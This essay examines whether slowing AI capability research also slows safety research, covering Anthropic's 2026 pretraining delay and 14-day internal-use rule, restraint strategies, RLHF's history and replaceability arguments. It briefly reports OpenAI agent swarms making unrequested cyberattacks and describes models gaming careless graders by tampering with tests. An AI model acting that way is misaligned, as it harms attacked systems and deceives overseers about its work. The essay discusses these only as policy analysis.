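# Slowing AI capability research: how it differs from slowing safety research, and whether a pause holds back the most careful developers

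## What it means to slow AI research, and who could do it

Slowing AI capability research means deliberately lowering the rate at which AI systems become more powerful. Its supporters mostly want to give the people who study how to control such systems time to catch up with the people who build them. Opponents reply that delay does harm too, for instance by making new medicines arrive later, or that a company or country that slows down alone will merely be overtaken by a less careful one. In 2022 few people took the proposal seriously. By the end of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, were asking for some version of it, and both companies had delayed some of their own work.

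### How developers build a frontier model

The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them. Pushing the frontier means building or releasing a system more capable than any rival's, or publishing a method that lets others do so.

Work on a new system starts with pretraining, the most expensive stage. Engineers use a very large computer to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers (its weights), on an enormous body of text and other data. At each step the network predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in the field only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He wants developers to compare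 their progress by a single number, perplexity. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that came next, the cross-entropy loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced ten equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

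A pretrained model can continue a text but needs further training to be much use as an assistant. In finetuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer's staff then use the model internally, including for research on the next model. Finally, the developer releases it to customers, usually with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. The order is loose in practice, and a developer may keep training a model that its staff already use.

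A slowdown can affect any of these stages without affecting the others, so news that a company has "paused" means little unless the stage is known. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, distinguished slowing the start of training runs from slowing releases in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Anthropic did both in 2026. It held back its model Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Later in the year it postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027, which did not affect the models already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also began to restrict internal use. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to make the next generation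 more capable, though its security and safety researchers may use it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Delaying a release and delaying pretraining have quite different effects. If a developer holds back a finished model, the public gets it later, but the developer can still study it and use it to build a successor, so its private models may get further ahead of what outsiders have seen. If the developer postpones pretraining, nobody has the next generation yet, including safety researchers. The developer still sells its existing models and can train them further. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about Anthropic's delay, Archimedes wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on training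 them further, as part of its normal cycle.

### Telling capability research from safety research

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Examples include designing a network that reaches a given perplexity with half the computation, and using reinforcement learning to take a model from writing short functions to completing software projects that would take a person a day. The definition includes efficiency because a developer that needs only half the computation for today's model can use the rest for a stronger one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of the AI-testing organisation METR, who sees such savings as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

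Safety research is work that makes AI systems behave as intended, or that measures and contains the harm they could do. Researchers call the first kind *alignment*. Examples of safety research include examining a model's internal signals to find out what it is computing, and testing whether an AI agent with network access will attack computers that nobody asked it to attack.

Most staff are easy to class as working on either capability or safety. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of employees, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

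Some work improves both safety and capability. One example is repairing the practice tasks ("environments") used in reinforcement learning. If a programming task has a careless grader, a model can earn a high score by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program, and training then reinforces the cheating. Repairing the grader makes the model more honest and probably a better programmer too, since only working code now earns the score. According to Mathur, Anthropic counts strengthening its environments as alignment work. There is a fair case for that, but a rival could count the same repair as product development. Under the 14-day rule, whether the work may go ahead depends on how it is classified, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic classifies its own work. An outside referee would remove the conflict of interest, but the repaired grader would be just as hard to classify.

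### Restraint by one developer and restraint by many

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, divides what he calls capability restraint into individual and collective forms. Individual restraint, which others call unilateral, is what one company or country can do on its own. Collective restraint involves several companies or countries slowing down, either by agreement or because an outside body such as a regulator requires it.

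One form of individual restraint is what Carlsmith calls *burning a lead*. A developer that is comfortably ahead of a rival can use some of those months for safety work and still be ahead when it resumes capability research. Leads are short, though. Mathur reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would use up about half its lead by stopping for six weeks. The plan also works less well the more companies adopt it, because they still race one another to build the leads they plan to burn.

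Carlsmith's other form is *dropping out of the race*, which means slowing or stopping even though rivals will go past. A developer might do this because it judges the risk of continuing too high, or because it refuses to cause a catastrophe even if somebody else will cause it anyway. It might also hope to reduce the pressure on the others a little, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would, without expecting them to. It could keep its safety teams, give them a larger share of its staff and computers, and publish what they find, though they would be working some distance behind the frontier. But the developers still in the race would continue to pose the danger it wanted to avoid, and Carlsmith thinks freely shared safety research helps only somewhat against that.

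In practice a developer may not know which of these it is doing, because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models.

Collective restraint would remove much of the weakness, if someone can bring it about. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about national law, though still rather pessimistic overall. He thinks a state could reasonably forbid a company to proceed with a system that might kill everyone until a neutral third party has certified that the company meets clear safety standards. Restraint between countries is harder because no body has authority over states as a state has over its companies, and Carlsmith doubts that people should want one, given how much power it would hold. That leaves treaties, inspection bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. He puts some weight on hardware, since frontier models need many chips from a very specific supply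 chain, which governments could control.

Carlsmith would also prefer restraint to take the form of a standing series of checks, with developers allowed to move to the next stage once they meet its standard. He warns against picturing it as one long pause after which the race resumes as before. The checks would have to allow alignment research on real models, since he wants the time for that research. He acknowledges that people who fear this research will itself produce capability breakthroughs may want to forbid it too.

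### From a neglected idea to company policy

The debate in its present form began in December 2022 with Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend years on enormously ambitious technical schemes but dismiss the idea of slowing the technology down. Her first guess was a strong "probably" on whether slowing AI was right, though she did not claim to know. She used the term broadly to include making less progress overall, shifting effort from riskier to safer lines of work, or halting some categories of system until people could be confident of their safety.

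The blogger Scott Alexander had already raised the main objections: pressure to slow down would mostly affect the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, letting reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Grace replied with a game and with a list of valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, including nuclear power and human cloning.

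In Grace's example, two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the better choice. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either or both players build, in which case each player loses ten more units. A player who builds alone then gets +9 half the time and −11 the other half, an average of −1, while both players get 0 if neither builds. If the rival builds, joining in averages −6 and abstaining −10. The best move is therefore to copy the rival. Carlsmith, who works through a similar example, compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Grace admits that she made up the numbers, and the result holds only if both players see the danger. Carlsmith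 points out that a player who does not believe in the danger may build whatever the other does.

In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could have said how to use the extra months. He argues that the models of that day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026 he now supported slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, the best known of them on the AI company Hugging Face.

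Amodei calls for "pacing", which he distinguishes from a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an objection to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome one that bound everybody. The question is reasonable, since a person can consistently oppose a unilateral pause and favour a collective one. OpenAI's leaders were more concerned that cautious developers would lose ground to the rest. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked for shared standards to prevent this, and mentioned that their own pause in September had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

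Whether this sort of restraint does any good depends on three questions. The first is whether slowing capability research also slows safety research. If Amodei is right that safety researchers need capable models to study, a developer that stops too early deprives them of those models. The second is whether holding back undoes the effects of pushing ahead. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but if that company then stops, its rivals keep what they have already learned from it. The third is whether restraint shifts the work to less careful developers, as Alexander fears. In this debate, a careful developer is one that spends more on safety and is more willing to delay a dangerous system. People disagree about which companies fit that description, and Alexander's worry is much weaker if none do.

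## Whether safety research slows down when capability research does

A researcher studying whether an AI agent will deceive its supervisors needs an agent capable of deception. Capability researchers build that agent, so a developer that stops building better models may also stop its safety researchers from finding problems that only better models have. Safety researchers also get many of their tools and much of their funding from capability research. But some safety work could continue without capability research, and how much a slowdown helps depends largely on how much of the work could.

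### What safety researchers get from capability research

Some dangerous behaviour does not show up in weak models. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, mentions that swarms of cooperating agents, long tasks and memory can cause problems that short tests tend to miss. Researchers can't learn what an agent would do on the third day of a project by studying one that loses track of its task after ten minutes.

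Safety researchers also use models in their work. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. The developer then trains the model on the results, so people label far fewer examples. This only works if the model is good enough to apply the principles. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* named the method, alongside models that write code, as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. By late 2026, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of them found by its models, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Amodei's November essay. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do alignment research too, largely because he considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow.

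It is hard to say how much AI tools speed up safety research, but there is an outside estimate for capability research. METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, as Tech Trenches reports. Most of the gain came from AI assisting human researchers, and METR warned that the evidence it had gathered from staff was very hard to interpret. Safety research may well gain less from the same tools, because a program can check whether a model solves more programming tasks, but it often takes human judgement to tell whether a model has become more honest. If so, stronger models would speed up both kinds of research, and capability research would still pull ahead.

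Frontier developers also employ many safety researchers, and they pay for those researchers and their computing time out of sales and investment, which depend on having good models to sell. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei adds that a company can more easily get its rivals to copy its safety practices when it is in the lead, although leading also speeds up the field.

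A developer that pauses does not immediately lose its funding for safety research, because it can keep selling its existing models. Its safety teams may even grow in the short run, as Anthropic's did when it moved capability staff to them during a six-week delay to pretraining. A long pause is riskier because customers may leave for a rival with better models, which would shrink the developer's whole budget, including the part for safety.

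### Belrose's argument that a pause would stall alignment research

In a 2023 essay against pausing AI, Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would confine alignment researchers to weak models. She wrote that before OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small experiments in reinforcement learning. Belrose thought this work had done very little to help anyone align powerful AI, and that some of it had done harm by spreading mistaken ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the field in those years, had admitted failure. In her account, progress came once researchers had large language models and could try methods such as Constitutional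 AI on them. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

Belrose's critics replied that the newer methods teach a model to play a more pleasant character but do not give it the goals that its developers want, so the danger remains. They also argued that if aligning a powerful AI is as hard as MIRI believed, its researchers were likely to fail, so their failure is only weak evidence that the problem is easier. That is right, but it does not answer Belrose's practical point that theorists with no system to test had trouble finding out which of their ideas were wrong. Belrose also had less reason than her critics to want extra time, because she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%.

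Her argument has weakened because the models that researchers lacked in 2019 now exist. During a pause in 2026, researchers would keep every model already trained, and they still have much work to do on those models. Parekh notes that Anthropic, for example, was still holding back the general release of new frontier models in late 2026 because it wanted better filters against misuse. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 is consistent with this reply.

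Researchers could not study the problems that first appear in the next generation of models during a pause. This would matter little in the first few months, when they have a backlog. After several years, they might return to the position Belrose described, with good theories about systems that nobody has built.

Many people who want to slow AI would therefore rather have the extra months shortly before AI becomes dangerous than earlier. Researchers would then have nearly dangerous models to study and to use as assistants, and governments would understand AI better. Carlsmith points out that time still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, because they too need enough time to finish it before the next, more dangerous stage.

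Whether developers can safely wait that long depends on whether models become very useful for research before they become dangerous. Some researchers expect them to, because models' skill at programming and mathematics has been growing faster than their misbehaviour or their skill at covert sabotage. Others guess that a model able to double the speed of the most important safety research would already be dangerous, so developers who waited for one before slowing down would be too late. In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, and AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, by METR's estimate. These events make the optimistic view harder to hold with confidence, but they don't settle the question, because the attacks were far from catastrophic.

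### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety researchers can also speed up capability research without meaning to. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced for modern neural networks in 2017. Christiano saw it as a first step towards aligning AI.

In RLHF, people look at two answers that a model has given to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. It adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as close as possible to

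1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores two points more than another should win about 88% of the time. The original model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the original model more likely to produce answers that score well. A developer can therefore train a model to be polite or helpful without writing a formula for either quality.

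Customers want polite and helpful models too. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Since efficiency counts as capability, this was a large advance in capability. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

Some people in the safety community concluded that RLHF had sped up the AI race and done more harm than good. Christiano defended the work in 2023. He thought it had little effect on the pace of AI, partly because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and because other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that safety researchers probably account for little of the field's progress, since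 they are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated models for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt when they found out. He also doubted that researchers could make much progress on harder alignment problems before they had a basic solution working.

Christiano was judging his own research, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without it. His claim that others would have made the same advance anyway is plausible, but the timing still matters. If RLHF brought forward a popular chatbot, and the investment that followed it, by even a year, safety researchers lost some of that year. But they also had far better models to study during that time than they would otherwise have had, which partly offset the loss.

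Some researchers keep ideas to themselves to avoid speeding up AI capabilities. MIRI has long kept part of its research secret. A few alignment researchers have similar worries about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because someone who understands how a network works may also see how to improve it. Critics say secrecy slows alignment research, because researchers build on one another's ideas and a withheld idea may be essential. One critic advised people to stop worrying about speeding up AI and ask only how to make it safer.

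Defenders of secrecy reply that the speed of AI progress is a safety matter because it determines how much time researchers have. They would decide case by case whether to keep an idea secret. For example, a safety researcher may have an idea that will matter only if it proves necessary for building advanced AI. If it is necessary, developers will eventually discover it, so the researcher can work out its safety consequences in private and publish them once the idea is public. This seems sensible for such ideas, but the researcher goes without any help colleagues could have given in the meantime.

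### A toy model

A small model makes it easier to see when slowing down helps. It comes from none of these writers, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that capability grows by *c* points a month and that AI becomes dangerous when it reaches *D* points. Safety grows by *a* + *b* × *c* points a month. The term *a* stands for progress that safety researchers make however fast capability is growing, for instance by studying the models they already have. The term *b* is the safety progress that comes with each new point of capability, through better models to study, better tools and more money. AI reaches the danger level after *D*/*c* months. By then, safety has reached

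(*D*/*c*) × (*a* + *b* × *c*) = *D* × (*a*/*c* + *b*).

The speed of capability research appears only in *a*/*c*. The other part contributes *D* × *b* by the time AI becomes dangerous, however slowly capability grows. The results below use *D* = 12 and *b* = 0.5.

| | *c* | *a* | Months to the danger level | Safety by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Capability research at half speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 18 |
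| Independent safety research at half speed too | 0.5 | 0.25 | 24 | 12 |
| Capability staff move to safety research | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 24 |

A slowdown helps as long as it reduces *a* by a smaller proportion than *c*. Belrose, in effect, thought that *a* was close to zero, in which case safety comes to 6 at any speed. She also feared that researchers without new models would pursue mistaken ideas. If they do, *a* is negative and slowing down makes things worse.

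If capability and safety research both run at half speed, the danger arrives a year later, but safety research is no further along by then than it would have been without the slowdown. Governments could use the extra year to pass laws, and the public could use it to understand the risks. Criminals would also have another year to misuse existing AI.

By the same formula, a project that speeds up both kinds of research helps if it raises *a* by a larger proportion than *c*. Starting from the first row of the table, suppose a project speeds up independent safety research by 10%. If it also speeds up capability research by 5%, safety by the danger level rises from 12 to about 12.3. If it speeds up capability research by 15%, safety falls to about 11.7. Far fewer people work on safety, so a useful idea can easily be a large addition to safety research and a small one to capability research. Christiano's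 defence of RLHF is close to this argument. The test is hard to apply in advance because researchers rarely know who else will use their results.

The timing of a slowdown matters if researchers learn more from stronger models. Suppose the model is changed so that *a* is 0.25 until capability reaches 6 points and 0.75 after that. With no slowdown, safety still reaches 12. Going at half speed for either the first six points or the last six delays dangerous AI by six months, but safety reaches 13.5 with the early slowdown and 16.5 with the late one. An early slowdown can also leave safety lower than no slowdown would, if developers save up ideas and computer chips and then rush. If they take the first half at half speed and the second half at double speed, AI becomes dangerous three months later, but safety reaches only 11.25 because researchers have half as long with the stronger models.

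All of this treats *c* as the speed of the whole field. If one developer slows down alone, even by a lot, *c* may fall very little.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic's 14-day rule of November 2026 delays capability research with a new frontier model but exempts safety and security work. In the toy model, this would lower *c* and leave *a* and *b* almost unchanged. According to UA.News, Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He presents it as an experiment and has proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

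According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that humans will lose control of AI after six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case six such delays would postpone that loss by 84 days.

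Anthropic's capability researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, although Häggström assumes, in Amodei's favour, that they make no progress. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose a little over two days of progress in a 14-day wait, or about 14 days over six generations. If it would make them twice as fast, they lose seven days per generation, or 42 over six. The rule therefore has more effect the more AI accelerates AI research, which is the situation Amodei is worried about, but at its present length the effect is small either way.

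The exemption for safety work causes a different problem, because it depends on what the researchers are trying to do. Anthropic has promised not to use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Suppose a team uses the model to build software that lets AI agents plan, run and debug alignment experiments without help. That work is exempt, but two weeks later another team could use the same software for capability experiments. RLHF would also have been exempt, since Christiano developed it for alignment. Anthropic could instead prohibit research whose results are likely to make future models more capable. That would rule out both cases, but also much of the safety research the exemption is meant to protect.

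At present, Anthropic decides which of its work counts as safety research. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Anthropic has outside evaluators on its premises who could in principle do this. However, Mowshowitz says that the companies have not given such evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. That is a serious obstacle, because an evaluator deciding whether a project is really capability research needs to see the details that a company most wants to hide from its rivals. When METR published its findings on Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

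Written reports from Anthropic would not fill the gap. Ball (2026) observes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei has conceded that Anthropic chooses what to include in its risk reports and what to leave out.

annawang proposes a rule that would be easier to check. Before using a new model internally, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model's weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, its staff could use that version for safety testing and nothing else. The auditor would know when the wait began and would not have to judge anyone's motives, because nearly all research with the model would have to wait, whatever its purpose. The rule would apply to versions saved partway through training as well as to the finished model, although the developer could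 continue training them. Anthropic's clock starts only after training, which matters if staff can already do useful research with an unfinished model.

Under this simpler rule, safety researchers could test the new model but could not use it as an assistant on their other projects, so during the wait they would be no better equipped than the capability researchers. A developer could instead keep the broader exemption and make doubtful projects wait. A 14-day wait would do little harm, since a safety team could work with the old model in the meantime. A legal wait of 90 days, which a government agency could extend, would hold back safety work much more. Amodei wants narrow exceptions for safety work in that case, according to UA.News. The agency would then have to decide which projects qualify.

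## Whether declining to push the frontier undoes what pushing it does

The pace of AI progress depends on the whole field, and each developer controls only its own part. A developer can push the frontier by going faster than its rivals, keep level with them, or stop. Arguments about whether a company "accelerates AI" often fail to distinguish these choices. A company that keeps level builds and sells systems about as good as the best on the market but leaves further advances to others. A company that stops does no more capability research, although it may keep selling its existing systems.

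### The baseline problem

Anyone who says that a company speeds up or slows down AI is comparing what the company does with something else it might have done, but people seldom specify the alternative. Suppose there are two AI companies. If the smaller one did not exist, the larger would need 14 months to release its next big model. With a competitor close behind, it hurries and needs only 12 months. If the smaller company goes all out, it can release an equally strong model in nine months.

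Suppose the smaller company keeps level with the frontier instead. Its chief executive can correctly say that this restraint delayed the model by three months compared with pushing the frontier. A critic can also correctly say that the company brought the model forward by two months compared with the company not existing.

The relevant comparison depends on the decision. Somebody wondering whether to found an AI company should ask what the field would look like without that company. A chief executive with a finished model needs to know what rivals will do if the company releases it and if it doesn't. Grace noticed in 2022 that people worried about AI readily agreed that they shouldn't actively speed it up, but rarely considered actively slowing it down. A company that only keeps level with its rivals may satisfy the people Grace describes without slowing AI development.

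In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He says Anthropic has looked for a middle way, which covers a wide range of speeds. Much of his case depends on a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and rivals then adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

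Mowshowitz likes this method but points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can use it from second or joint first place. If so, it is a reason to keep up with the frontier, not to push it. Mowshowitz also thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces its rivals to do the same.

### How much of the work rivals would replace

When a developer stops, some of its staff take jobs with rivals, its customers buy other models, and investors put their money elsewhere. Let *s* be the share of frontier progress that the developer supplies, and *r* the fraction of its staff, money and customers that moves to rivals. If those resources are as productive in their new home, the whole field slows by

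*s* × (1 − *r*).

With *s* = 20% and *r* = 80%, the slowdown is 20% × 20%, or 4%. Progress that would have taken the field 24 months takes 25. The table keeps *s* at 20% and varies *r*.

| *r* | Net slowdown | Time to make 24 months' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30 months |
| 50% | 10% | 26.7 months |
| 80% | 4% | 25 months |
| 90% | 2% | 24.5 months |
| 100% | 0% | 24 months |

Small disagreements about *r* matter a lot when *r* is high, because going from 80% to 90% halves the slowdown. Two people who agree that a company supplies a fifth of all progress can still disagree about whether it would achieve anything by stopping.

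*r* is high if customers can switch easily. Mathur reported that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a customer who changes supplier gives up little. Chips may move to rivals even faster than customers do, since a rival can rent whatever scarce capacity the developer gives up. A developer can hold *r* down by keeping its staff and chips and giving them other work. During its six-week pretraining delay, Anthropic kept selling its models and moved capability researchers to safety projects, so rivals probably gained very little. They would gain much more from a two-year stop. Even then, some employees who had joined a company because they thought it was careful might leave the field rather than work for a competitor.

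If one developer declines to build a system, others will probably go ahead, but this shows only that *r* is above zero. If somebody else would have built the same system two years later, the developer that built it first still left everyone with two years less before it arrived. Some people think *r* is bound to be close to 100%, because a large core of researchers see no serious danger in AI and will carry on whatever anyone else does, while chips get cheaper every year and put a given system within reach of more people. Amodei has used a similar argument. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an earlier essay of Amodei's in effect affirmed his commitment to racing and said flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

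Grace calls it a bad mental habit to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. One of her examples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. A great need and a published discovery were not enough to make someone else do it promptly. Penicillin is an imperfect comparison, because nobody was racing Fleming, while several very rich companies are already trying to build the same kind of AI. For a frontier developer in 2026, 80% seems a more reasonable guess than 20%, at least for a long stop.

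### What a leading release does to rivals

Pushing the frontier also affects rivals who gain no staff or customers from it. They see that something is possible, their executives worry about falling behind, and hesitant investors become willing to fund the work. Rivals may also copy the technique, but a release can spur them on even if they learn nothing about how the system works.

The best-known example is Google's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google already had much of the technology before ChatGPT. It had presented a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. ChatGPT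 therefore seems to have changed what Google was willing to release, and how soon.

ChatGPT's effect on Google's spending is harder to make out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024, so spending barely rose in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. However, the totals include offices, and the reaction may have come late because data centres take time to build. By 2024 Google also had stronger competitors and more customers for AI, so it might have spent much of the extra money even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

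Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views, one commenter suggested that word of Claude's abilities had nevertheless reached OpenAI's staff, and put about 30% on the hypothesis that ChatGPT owed a good deal to someone at OpenAI seeing or hearing about a demonstration of Claude. This is a guess and deserves little weight. Another participant ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers.

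Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is a rare real case of a company declining to push the frontier. OpenAI set off a wave of excitement about AI before the end of that year. If releasing Claude would have caused the same excitement, Anthropic delayed it by less than a year.

Pushing the frontier is also hard to reverse because it spurs rivals to speed up. Suppose the field makes 100 units of progress a month, 20 from one developer and 80 from its rivals. The developer pushes and raises its own output to 25. Its rivals respond by raising theirs by 5%, to 84, which brings the total to 109. If the developer then stops altogether and 80% of its 25 units moves to the rivals, they produce 84 + 20 = 104. The field is still moving faster than before the push, even without the developer. If the developer had stopped without pushing first, the total would have been 80 + 16 = 96.

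The 5% is a made-up figure, and rivals might relax with one fewer competitor. But they would have to drop all their extra effort just to bring the field back to 100. They may not do that, because they have already signed the contracts and bought the chips.

Another company at the frontier could in principle slow AI down by reducing investment. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the release of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, argues that investors would pay heavily for a monopoly on the best AI, since a monopolist can charge high prices. If several companies have similar products, investors can't tell which will win and expect lower profits. In its example, investors give X billion dollars to OpenAI alone, but only X/3 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic.

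One reader asked whether competition was therefore supposed to produce worse products. Other critics doubted that Anthropic had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and thought that Anthropic's venture capital would otherwise have gone to other AI start-ups. Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars while competing with several near-equals, which suggests that investors do not need a monopoly.

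### Whether "someone else will do it anyway" is an excuse

If *r* were exactly 100% and a developer had no other influence on its rivals, the developer could say its work made no difference, because equally powerful systems would arrive just as soon without it. Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover observes that most of us are disinclined to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously in particular cases, but that it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences.

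Glover also discusses the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where each of a hundred people is about to eat a bowl of a hundred baked beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one bowl and plainly harms somebody. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers again go hungry. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that a bandit who causes an unnoticeably small part of a harm is responsible for that fraction of it.

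Under this principle, a developer can't defend pushing the frontier by dismissing a 4% change in the field's speed as nothing if that speed matters a great deal. But the principle doesn't rule out the excuse that someone else will do it, because if *r* is 100%, none of the harm is left to assign to the developer.

A consequentialist can still ask whether *r* is really 100%. Glover thinks that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A developer that stops in public may make it easier for researchers elsewhere to refuse work, or for a government to act. People also have a motive to overestimate *r*, so a company that earns billions from AI is badly placed to judge whether its own departure would matter. Pomona College's course notes on Glover, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, raise the worry that people would use specious arguments about making no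 difference to rationalise terrible behaviour.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), notes for an earlier version of the course, contains a reply to Glover's assumption that an act matters only through the difference it makes to others. Someone who cares about fairness may think an unfair act is bad even if it burdens nobody. If four developers hold back and a fifth races ahead, the fifth benefits from the others' restraint and is not excused by the fact that powerful AI arrived no sooner. Fairness seems a good reason to join a collective slowdown, but it is a much weaker reason to slow down alone, because there is then no shared effort to exploit.

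Many philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. They think it worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out, even though he drowns in both cases. In 1973, Bernard Williams described a case close to an AI developer's situation. George, an unemployed chemist, can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal. Taking the job looks right if judged by its consequences. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

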